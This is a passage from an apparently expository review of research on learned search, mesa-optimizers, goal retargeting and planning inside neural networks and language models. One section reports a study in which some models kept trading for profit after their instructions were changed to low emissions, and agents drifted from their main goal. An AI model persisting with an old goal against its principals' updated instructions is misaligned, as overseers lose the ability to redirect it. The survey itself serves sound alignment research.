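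It is less clear whether the strength of a path's activity is an evaluation. The strength determines which path survives and passes negative information about walls back to earlier squares. Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to a value function, the part of a planning program that estimates how good a position or action is. But a good path on a large board can have weak activity just because it is long, and on ordinary boards the strength doesn't reflect the penalty for each step.

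They tested this by placing two unfinished paths in the network's memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each had two squares left to reach the target. The network chose the longer path because that path's activity was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter path. The network chose whichever valid path connected first and used the strength of the activity to break ties.

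Breadth-first search, one of the simplest search methods, does something similar. It tries every route of one step, then every route of two steps, and so on until it reaches the goal. It finds a shortest route without scoring any route for length, because it tries shorter routes first. The only evaluation it needs is a check of whether each route is possible and has reached the goal. The Sokoban network appears to make roughly this check, with an added preference for straight lines, so it meets the narrow definition in a weak form.

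The network may estimate path length in a separate output that predicts future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels. Training uses the prediction, but the network doesn't need it to choose a move.

### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network is a mesa-optimizer and that it settles whether such systems can exist. As evidence, they cite its planning process and the path activity that they regard as a learned value function. They consider its failure to count steps a harmless difference between what training rewarded and the objective the network learned.

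The description of the algorithm became more cautious between the early and published versions of the paper. The early version, *Interpreting learned search*, compares the algorithm to classic bidirectional search but also lists differences. For example, the strength of a path settles through signals running in both directions, whereas an ordinary program would calculate a value and store it. The published version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, doesn't have "search" in its title. Its abstract calls the algorithm "planning-like", although the body still describes bidirectional search.

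In slides for a 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they found "sort of a value function", but they still present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. They define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. That standard is hard for this network to meet because it often settles on the first path to connect.

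Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the paths can serve as the space of possibilities, and their extension, pruning and competition as the search process. It is doubtful whether the network has an explicit objective. Some channels mark the targets, and paths grow from them, so the goal of getting boxes to targets is present in the network. But researchers have not found a part that scores a finished plan against that goal. The goal mostly affects where paths start and stop. This resembles the path-finder that avoids toll roads by never generating routes that use them.

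The Sokoban network is a borderline case because Hubinger would limit the term to models with a relatively coherent search process and objective. The claim is reasonable if an objective can be spread through the parts of the network that generate plans, but too strong if the network needs a separate standard for judging them.

There is less evidence that the network meets the broad definition. It can plan for many arrangements of walls, boxes and targets, including some on boards much larger than those it trained on. But these are all versions of one task, and the experiments changed the network's route but not its goal. A process that turns "any goal from a wide range" into a plan would also have to handle goals other than pushing boxes to whichever squares the level marks as targets.

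## Can the network's goal be replaced?

Bush and colleagues changed their Sokoban network's plan but not its goal. A test of retargetability instead changes the goal and leaves the network to find the plan. Researchers can change the goal through the input, internal activity or weights, but a network that doesn't search could pass a weak test using any of these methods.

### Input, activity and weights

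The input is the easiest thing to change: a researcher can mark a different destination on the map or rewrite a language model's instructions. (Whether a new prompt changes a model's goal or only its task is disputed.) If the network then heads for the new destination or follows the new instructions, it can handle more than one goal. But so can the table of memorised routes, and a network could also learn a separate response for each goal used in training.

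The second option is to keep the input the same and overwrite the activity that seems to represent the goal. If the output changes to suit the new goal, this shows that the network stores something like a goal and that later layers use it, but not that those layers search. For example, if the table program first copies the destination into memory, changing that copy from Dale to Cedar makes the program return the memorised route to Cedar.

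An edit might also change what the network registers about its surroundings without changing its goal. Take a thermostat set to 20 degrees. If someone turns the dial down to 16, the heating comes on only below 16. The same happens if someone instead fits a sensor that reads four degrees too high. Nobody could tell from a record of the room's temperature whether the dial or the sensor had been changed.

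Finally, researchers can change the weights, by training the network further or by copying weights from another network. If a small change redirects the network and everything else still works, the goal is probably separate from the rest of the network. But new weights can also contain new responses, just as replacing a page of the route table changes what the program does without giving it any ability to plan.

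### What a strong test needs

A strong test gives the network a goal it never trained on, so it can't have memorised a response. The edit to the network is small and local, because a large one could itself supply the new behaviour. To pass, the network must pursue the new goal competently over many steps, since a reflex could explain a single changed move. It must also keep its other abilities, to rule out that the edit merely damaged whatever was competing with the new behaviour.

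A network might have learned to travel to Alder, Birch and Cedar but never to Dale. A table built from the same experience would have no entries for Dale. The straight-line rule would still work on most trips to Dale, so the tester would also need to test the trip from Birch to Dale after the flood, where the rule fails.

A network that passed this test would come close to meeting the broad definition of search, at least for the kinds of goal tested, though it might still not compare candidates. Failing wouldn't rule out search, because, as Rohin Shah argued, a search can depend on heuristics that suit only its old goal.

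Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use "retargetable" in a different, formal sense. They consider any decision procedure with a parameter, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if some rearrangement of the parameter makes B more likely than A whenever A was more likely before. A program that ignores its goal and picks at random from one outcome in A and two in B meets this definition because A is never more likely, while a program that always picks A does not. In their work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), the retargetable procedure is the training process, so their results don't show whether anyone could replace the goal of a finished network.

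### New goals through the input

In early 2023, a researcher working with FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, trained a recurrent network to draw the path between two marked squares in a maze. The researcher trained it on 9 by 9 mazes and scored its output after a random number of passes through its layers, which encouraged it to find a usable answer quickly. The researcher then gave it a 33 by 33 maze and plotted its output over 40 passes.

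The network appears to start with dead ends, which are open squares with walls on three sides. It marks these as off the path and the two endpoints as on it, and the marks spread along the corridors with each pass. At a junction, the spread waits until marks have arrived from all the branches but one. The junction then becomes "on" if one of those marks is "on", and "off" otherwise. Eventually only the route between the endpoints is left. Programmers call this method dead-end filling. The researcher inferred from the plots that the network uses it, and didn't test this with interventions.

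This network can connect any two squares, even in mazes much larger than those it trained on, and it needs many steps to do so. But it doesn't have to compare routes, because these mazes have no loops, so only one route joins any two squares. On the flooded map of the four towns, dead-end filling could not choose between Birch–Cedar–Dale and the longer route through Alder first, since neither contains a dead end. Every goal the network can be given has the form "connect these two squares". The researcher considered it technically a learned optimizer but called its range of goals very limited.

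Language models accept far more varied goals, but they don't always drop the old goal when given a new one. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated share portfolio. They first used the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the text) to tell the model to maximise profit. After 15 steps, they rewrote it to ask for low emissions and ran 10 more steps, with the model's earlier trades still in the text. The two goals required different shares. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept trading as before, but the version of Sonnet that reasons in writing first mostly switched.

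The models that kept pursuing profit may still have been able to invest for low emissions. Their input also included their own past trades, which were consistent with seeking profit. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, found something similar when they told agents to pursue profit for a while and then return to their main goal of low emissions. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially from the main goal, and agents drifted more the longer they had pursued profit.

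Associations from training can also interfere with the goal a model is given. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B could reach a goal square on a grid drawn in text. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress.

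### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

The best-known attempt to replace a network's goal by changing its internal activity is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023). Their network has 3.5 million weights, sees a picture of a maze and moves one square at a time. During training, it had to reach cheese that was always in the 5 by 5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Predictions of which it will do, based on three measures of distance, are 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

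About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activity. In 11 of them, high activity marks the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced their activity with activity from another maze and looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at that square changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The 11 channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, but they seem to carry something else too.

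They then set a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 at that layer, to 5.5. The network often went to the part of the maze that matched the edit and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked across a whole maze, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps on the direct path to the square and each p is the probability that the edited network makes the right move at that step. On 13 by 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. These figures sound better than they are. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. It could still arrive after a wrong turn, and the averages hide large differences between squares.

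Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

The edit is very small and local, and the network sometimes follows it for many steps. But it looks more like the faulty sensor than the dial. Mini and colleagues also recorded how activity differed between the same maze with and without cheese. When they subtracted this difference, the network often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. When they added it, the network was no more likely to go for the cheese. This suggests that the channels carry information to later layers about where the cheese is, not how strongly to favour it. The researchers moved the network's target but didn't give it a different kind of target. The experiment also leaves open whether the network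 searches, because they studied where it goes, not how it finds the way.

### Similar edits in robots and language models

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes edits that redirected a robot arm controlled by MolmoAct2, a model that turns images and a written instruction into movements. Two objects sat at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction named one of them. The researchers split the model's activity into simpler features and searched for the smallest set of edits that sent the arm towards the other object. In 52 new comparisons with the images and instruction unchanged, these edits reproduced 79% to almost 100% of the effect of copying in the full activity.

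The edits were made at three sites, and only the first, the word that names the object, resembles a change of goal. Editing the second, the image, changes what the model represents as being on the table, and editing the third, just before the output, changes where the arm reaches. Editing a single feature at the third site recovered 99.7%, the highest figure, while editing the word recovered 79% to 84%. The measurements cover only the first stretch of predicted movement, so they show that the edits redirected the reach, but not that the model competently pursued a new goal.

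Small edits worked much less well in GPT-OSS-20B. Arghal and colleagues could read the approximate position of the goal from the model's activity. They then copied in activity from a run where the goal or the agent was somewhere else and the right move was different. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Copying every layer did change it, but only when the activity was copied at the grid's symbols or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is almost the same as giving it a new grid, so this doesn't show that the model has a separate goal that one could replace.

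*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model's move was much easier to change through its written reasoning than through its internal activity. The researchers gave the model the grid from one decision and part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made on that grid only 13% to 17%. They also edited the model's activity near the end of its reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction did, and replacing all the activity over the last 12 pieces of text did so in 20.8%.

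A researcher who wants to redirect such a model may therefore do better by editing its chain of thought. But borrowed reasoning may already state that the next move is "left", in which case the model doesn't have to plan anything. The experiment also measured only single moves and didn't test whether the model would pursue a new destination.

Choosing a tool is another one-step decision. According to *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), editing a model's activity could change which tool it called, even after the researchers added or removed five tools. The edits worked for 18 to 20 of 20 pairs of tools in two models with four billion weights, and for 11 of 20 in Llama 3.1 8B. They never worked for near-synonyms such as "send_email" and "send_message".

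### Replacing a rhyme

Rhyming is a better test because a poet has to prepare for the last word of a line. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before it began the line. When they inserted a different word into the model's internal activity at the preceding line break, the new line ended with that word in 70% of cases across a sample of 25 poems.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They changed the activity at a single point before the second line of a couplet, using the average difference between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. One line that had ended in "sing" instead ended with "bathed in a golden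 light".

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found almost no such effect in four models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion weights. A word inserted at the line break usually became the first word of the next line, not the last. Jacopin also replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin considers this a limit on the original finding, not a refutation.

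Model size may explain part of the disagreement. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that editing rhyme features changed the words before the rhyme by more than ordinary random variation would in models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, but not in models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion. Maar and colleagues, however, found an effect in models with only a billion weights. The position of the edit may matter too. Maar and colleagues used whichever position worked best, which could be the last word of the first line, whereas Jacopin's replacement changed only the line break after it. A small model might use that last word directly when it produces the rhyme, in which case changing the line break would do nothing. Changing the last word would work, but it would be closer to changing the input than to replacing a plan.

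Even the successful edits replace one familiar rhyme with another a few words ahead. They are good evidence that some models prepare for a later word, but they only weakly test whether the same mechanism would work for an unfamiliar goal.

### Goals in the weights

In *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush, who also worked on the Sokoban network, tested a small version of the proposal to "retarget the search". The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for 1 billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Bush chose Craftax because its long chains of tasks might encourage an agent to reason about goals and subgoals.

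Bush first trained linear probes to predict which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. They were accurate, but so were probes trained only on the agent's input. What the agent can see and what it is carrying usually make the next task obvious, so the probes revealed no information about goals beyond what was in the input. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations didn't make it pursue other goals.

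Linear probes can miss a lot of information, though. In GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues identified the contents of 75.7% of squares on 11 by 11 grids with a non-linear probe but only 39.1% with a linear one.

Changing the weights worked much better. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding each for one thing, such as killing cows, and penalising large changes to its weights. Bush then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original agent to score as well as the retrained copy. Depending on the weights it received, it made torches, built bridges across water or hunted cows.

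Bush interprets this as evidence of reflexes linked to goals rather than long-range reasoning that one can redirect to a new goal. Suppose the agent scores "attack the cow" at 1 and "collect wood" at 2 when both are possible. Raising the first score to 3 makes it attack the cow instead, but it still only reacts to what is in front of it. Most of the rewarded tasks were already useful in the normal game, so the agent probably had suitable reflexes for the extra training to strengthen. The transplanted weights also seemed specific to particular goals. Bush found no common set of goal weights that one could set to any goal, and so no way to make the agent pursue an arbitrary one.

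The experiment fails the strong test mainly because the transplanted weights came from agents that had already trained on the new goal. The scores also measure only success at that goal, so they don't show whether the agent could still do everything else. Bush leaves open whether some of the weights evaluate actions against goals. Bush also suggests that agents built on language models might be easier to redirect because they could have learned about almost any goal from text.

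Further training doesn't necessarily remove an old goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then trained 96 of them again, usually with a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Agents still favoured features of their first training object, even when the second training object didn't share them.

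The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, including between objects they had never seen. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. For about 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent that simply responds more strongly to some shapes than to others would produce this pattern, so consistent preferences don't show that it plans. Testing a retrained agent only on its second object would not reveal that the first one still attracted it.

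## How wide a range of problems makes search general?

A network can accept new goals and still solve only a narrow range of problems. The maze network that fills in dead ends can find a path between any two squares, but it can't do anything else. Anyone who says a network has general-purpose search therefore needs to say which range of problems they mean.

The number of problems a method can solve is a poor measure of its range, as the example of Gauss-Jordan elimination shows. A better measure is what can change in a problem without breaking the method. In Sokoban, the boxes' starting positions, the player's goal, or the rules could change. When the Sokoban network solved a 40 by 40 level, the board was new but the goal and rules were the same.

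### Why no method is best at everything

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if a method does better than others on one class of problems, it must do worse on another. An earlier version, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, states that all search methods have exactly the same average performance over all possible problems.

For example, suppose a prize is under one of four squares in a row. Each square also hides a number, which is 3 at the prize and one less for every step away from it. A searcher who uncovers the first square and finds a 1 can go straight to the third square, where the prize must be. Averaged over the four possible positions, this searcher needs 1.75 looks. Someone who ignores the numbers and works from left to right needs 2.5.

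Now suppose someone places the numbers 0 to 3 at random, with the prize still under the 3. Over all 24 possible arrangements, both searchers need 2.5 looks on average. The number under the first square no longer helps predict which of the other three has the prize, so the clever searcher's rule is no better than ignoring the numbers.

The theorem assumes that every possible arrangement counts equally, and it measures only looks at new squares, not the time a searcher spends deciding where to look. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) discusses a sharper version, in which all methods perform equally on a uniform average over a finite set of problems if and only if shuffling the values of any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. The first version of the prize game fails this condition, which is why one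 searcher could do better than the other. For example, shuffling 3, 2, 1, 0 into 3, 0, 2, 1 gives numbers that no longer fall by one with each step from the prize.

Real environments are more like the first version of the game. Towns that are close together on a map are usually a short drive apart, and a plan that works today will often work tomorrow. The theorem therefore allows a method that does well on most problems people care about, but not one that does better than others without any assumptions about its problems. Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, conclude that a method has to use knowledge specific to its problems to do better than random.

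This supports Wentworth's decision to require only a broad range of problems, ideally in a realistic environment. Wentworth's own reason was the lack of an efficient method for NP-hard problems. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, so such a method has not been ruled out. Neither argument settles how broad the range has to be.

### Breadth and power in the General Problem Solver

Researchers ran into the difficulty of combining breadth with power early on. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, one of the first programs to separate the method of solving problems from the problems being solved. A user described the possible situations, the allowed moves and the goal, and supplied a table of which moves reduce which differences between a situation and the goal. The program picked the most important difference between the current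 situation and the goal, then looked for a move that would reduce it. If it couldn't make that move yet, it set a subgoal of making the move possible.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three discs sit on the left peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move them to the right peg one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The most important difference between the starting position and the goal is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. It can't move to the right peg until the other two are on the middle peg, so getting them there becomes a subgoal. The medium disc can't move to the middle peg until the smallest is on the right peg, and the smallest can move there at once. Working back through the subgoals this way gives the shortest solution, which has seven moves.

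With other descriptions and tables, the same program could solve river-crossing puzzles, prove simple theorems in logic and work out some integrals. By 1969, Newell and George Ernst had tried it on eleven kinds of task, most of them small. They found it hard to make the program's way of describing problems more general without making its methods less effective.

A specialised method for the Tower of Hanoi is much simpler than the General Problem Solver. On odd-numbered moves, the smallest disc goes to the next peg in the repeating order left, right, middle. On even-numbered moves, the method makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. This gives the same seven moves without goals or subgoals, but it doesn't work for river-crossing puzzles. Someone had to understand the Tower of Hanoi to write this method, and that understanding was not built into the General Problem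 Solver.

Rohin Shah's objection to retargeting a network's search, that training for a single goal favours heuristics specific to it, relies on the same trade-off.

The General Problem Solver also used one mechanism for many kinds of task. But people supplied the task description and the table of differences each time, which was often the hardest part. A network with general-purpose search would have to produce both itself.

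### What an agent must learn to reach many goals

An agent that can reach many goals in an environment must have learned a lot about how the environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a precise version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and every state is reachable from every other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They call these probabilities a world model.

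A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "find the engineer, then report the fault", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success has to be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is between 0 and 1.

Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out the world model. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the error in the estimate is at most

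√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that handles goals up to depth 101, and at most about 0.007 for one that handles goals up to depth 10,001.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then have the door open on at most six of ten pushes, or turn right and then have the door open on more than six. The chance of more than six openings is 65%, so a good agent turns right. If the researcher changes "six" to "seven", the chance falls to 38%, and a good agent turns left. The switch at seven shows that the probability of the door opening is about 0.7. Longer sequences of pushes give a more precise estimate.

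The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues constructed one that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are, so its actions give no information about them.

They also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

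In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. An agent that acts partly at random must therefore still learn about its environment, although the model one can recover from it is less precise. Cifuentes also showed that the theorem holds when the agent can handle only a much smaller set of goals.

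### Why a world model is not yet search

An agent that meets Richens and colleagues' condition nearly satisfies the broad definition of search, since it takes many different goals as input and achieves them. So in environments like theirs, search in the broad sense requires a world model.

The theorem doesn't show that the agent compares plans. An agent could be an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal in every situation. A researcher could still recover the figure of 0.7 by offering it the bets about the door, but no entry contains that figure, and nothing in the agent predicts what the door will do. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

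An agent that stores an explicit model still needs a way to use it. For example, a road map of the four towns gives the length of every road, but someone using the map has to work out the route.

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use the phrase "world model" for a wide range of systems, and even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. In that broad sense, finding that a network has a world model may tell us little more than that it acts well.

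Richens and colleagues also suggest that an agent could learn enough from a set of simple tasks to generalise, in principle, to any task. Their argument is about information. The enormous table has no answer for a goal it doesn't list, although it contains enough information for someone to extract the model and use it to plan for that goal.

### One model or one mechanism?

General-purpose search would require one mechanism that works in many domains. A language model can write a poem, fix a program and add two numbers, but it might use a separate mechanism for each.

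There is good evidence that language models share some mechanisms across tasks in this way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers approximated the model's activity with millions of simpler components called features, many of which stand for recognisable concepts. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. The same feature is active when the model predicts the end time of an astronomical measurement or the year in which a journal published a volume. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model changed the year in a citation from 1995 to 1998.

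The model also shares mechanisms between languages. Lindsey and colleagues took features from an English prompt that make the model look for a synonym, and substituted them for the features that make it look for an opposite. The model then gave synonyms in French and Chinese as well as English. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

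These experiments show what evidence of a shared planning mechanism could look like, even though adding digits and finding opposites are not search. Researchers would find the mechanism in one domain, change it in another, and predict the result.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares a rhyme

Most evidence of planning inside language models concerns words that a model prepares before it writes them. This differs from the plans a model writes out in its chain of thought, which anyone can read.

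Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme at the last moment.

When researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. These features also helped to produce the word "like" earlier in the line, which suggests that the model was leading up to the rhyme. In another test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at different points in the text. These changes affected the last word only when made at the line break.

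They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some features. They say their methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as proof that these mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

The model represents two candidates at once, which is close to what the narrow definition predicts, but nobody has shown that it evaluates them. It might choose "rabbit" simply because the word "carrot" activates "rabbit" more strongly, without checking which word would make a better line. Suppressing "rabbit" doesn't settle this, because it removes one option instead of changing how the model rates it.

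### A smaller model that improvises

Another model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote a rhyme for the same line without any sign of planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested this open Google model, which has about two billion weights, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Given the line, it produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

Nainani and colleagues use two criteria for planning. The first, future-token encoding, requires a feature that promotes a word the model will write later. The second, precursor influence, requires that suppressing this feature early changes the next word and at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the text. If a feature promotes the later word but affects the output only immediately before that word, they call this improvisation.

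In the couplet, no feature met both criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word. At that point, some features tracked sounds and others tracked the idea of compulsion in "had to grab", and together they seem to have produced "habit".

The researchers also tested 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. They excluded cases where the later word was already in the prompt, or where suppressing the feature made the model write nonsense.

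In one of the planning cases, the model wrote a program to sort a list of pairs by their second element. In Python, this requires a rule that contains the number 1, because Python counts from 0. Features for "1" were already active while the model was writing the code just before this rule. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket early and left out the rule, so the program sorted the list wrongly.

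A less convincing case involves computing tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The model normally uses the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, but it switched to a faulty method when the researchers suppressed features for "2". They traced this plan back to a feature in the model's first layer at the word "find", which comes before the name of the number in the prompt. Activity at one word in this kind of model can't depend on later words, so that feature can't represent a decision about how to compute tetrahedral numbers. It is more likely a general association that later steps use.

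Nainani and colleagues then compared this model with an earlier version that Google had not yet trained to follow instructions. The earlier version solved all 11 of the improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and the minus sign led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign made the model write the right one. The researchers describe these as competing plans. But as with "rabbit" and "habit", one option appearing after the other was removed doesn't show that the model had compared them.

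### "An" before "accountant"

Sometimes a model has to prepare for a word only slightly ahead of time. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", it has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen) uses sentences like this to study Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights.

One definition of planning has two conditions. A representation of a later word has to cause the model to write that word, and also to write something before it that makes the word fit. A successful probe isn't enough under this definition, because a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, for example, is easy to predict several numbers ahead even though it isn't planning.

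Only the model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". On a similar task, some of the smaller models found the answer but got the verb before it wrong. They worked out that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the larger models, features for the planned word were active before the article. Suppressing them made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five made it more likely, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. These changes had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is the default.

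A simpler explanation is that "accountant" and "an" have similar representations, so activating one directly promotes the other. The researchers tested this by boosting the planned word while keeping other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the planned word must act partly through other features that promote "an".

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all of their models, even the smallest. When they pushed a model's answer from a noun such as "eye" towards one such as "heart", the model wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. This result doesn't contradict the small Qwen models' failure to choose "an" by themselves, because Maar and colleagues had their models answer questions instead of completing sentences, and they changed the models' activity directly.

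Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning on couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, it produced a new rhyme about 40% of the time, and some of the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. They then removed the last word of the new line and had the model fill it in, while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It did no better than with the original line, so the changed words did not seem to help it reach the rhyme.

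The model mostly began the second line of a couplet without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, it copied the rhyming sound from the first. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word appeared a little earlier, such as one for "night" before the phrase "in the night".

Maar and colleagues got a more positive result with a different test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model fill in the gap. All of their models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the second line must have helped. Hanna and Ameisen's test may have missed this because they kept pushing the model towards the rhyme while it filled the gap.

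### Which models store the rhyme at the line break?

Information about a rhyme can be present at the line break without affecting the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, especially in the largest models. Ma and Rui call this a planning-compatible representation. They call a position a causally active planning site only if replacing its activity with activity from another couplet also changes the rhyme.

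Only Gemma-3-27B had such a site at the line break. At the most effective layer, the replacement produced the other couplet's rhyme 63% of the time, although the uncertainty is large (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. The replacement had almost no effect in every other model. These models seem to take the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line whenever they use it.

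In Gemma-3-27B, the position that influences the rhyme shifts from the last word of the first line to the line break at about layer 30. Replacing activity at the last word changes the rhyme before that layer, while replacing activity at the line break changes it afterward. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads.

Maar and colleagues, by contrast, call implicit planning a "universal mechanism". Much of the disagreement comes from which positions in the text they accept as evidence of planning. All of the models they tested responded to changes at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to changes at the line break. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, so the two studies' measurements largely agree.

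*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported that two smaller models also chose rhymes at a specific planning site. A revised version explains that this site was the last position in the prompt and that the line break had no effect in these models. In one example, adding a feature for "around" at the last position raised the probability of that word from almost zero to 46%. But only the last word of the line was missing in this example, so the result fits improvisation just as well as planning.

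Jacopin also concludes that both models "search" for a rhyme, because rhyming words appear in their middle layers, although only one model keeps them active until the output. This use of "search" is much looser than either the narrow or the broad definition.

### What the criteria require

The studies use different criteria for planning. Lindsey and colleagues don't give a formal definition, so their column lists what their experiments showed.

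| | Lindsey and colleagues | Nainani and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues | Ma and Rui |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity represents the later word or rhyme in advance | Shown | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Changing this activity changes the later word or rhyme | Shown | Required | Required | Required | Required for an active site |
| The words in between change too | Shown | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
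| The words in between suit the later word or rhyme | Shown in examples | Not required | Required | Required | Not required |
| The model scores alternatives | Not shown | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
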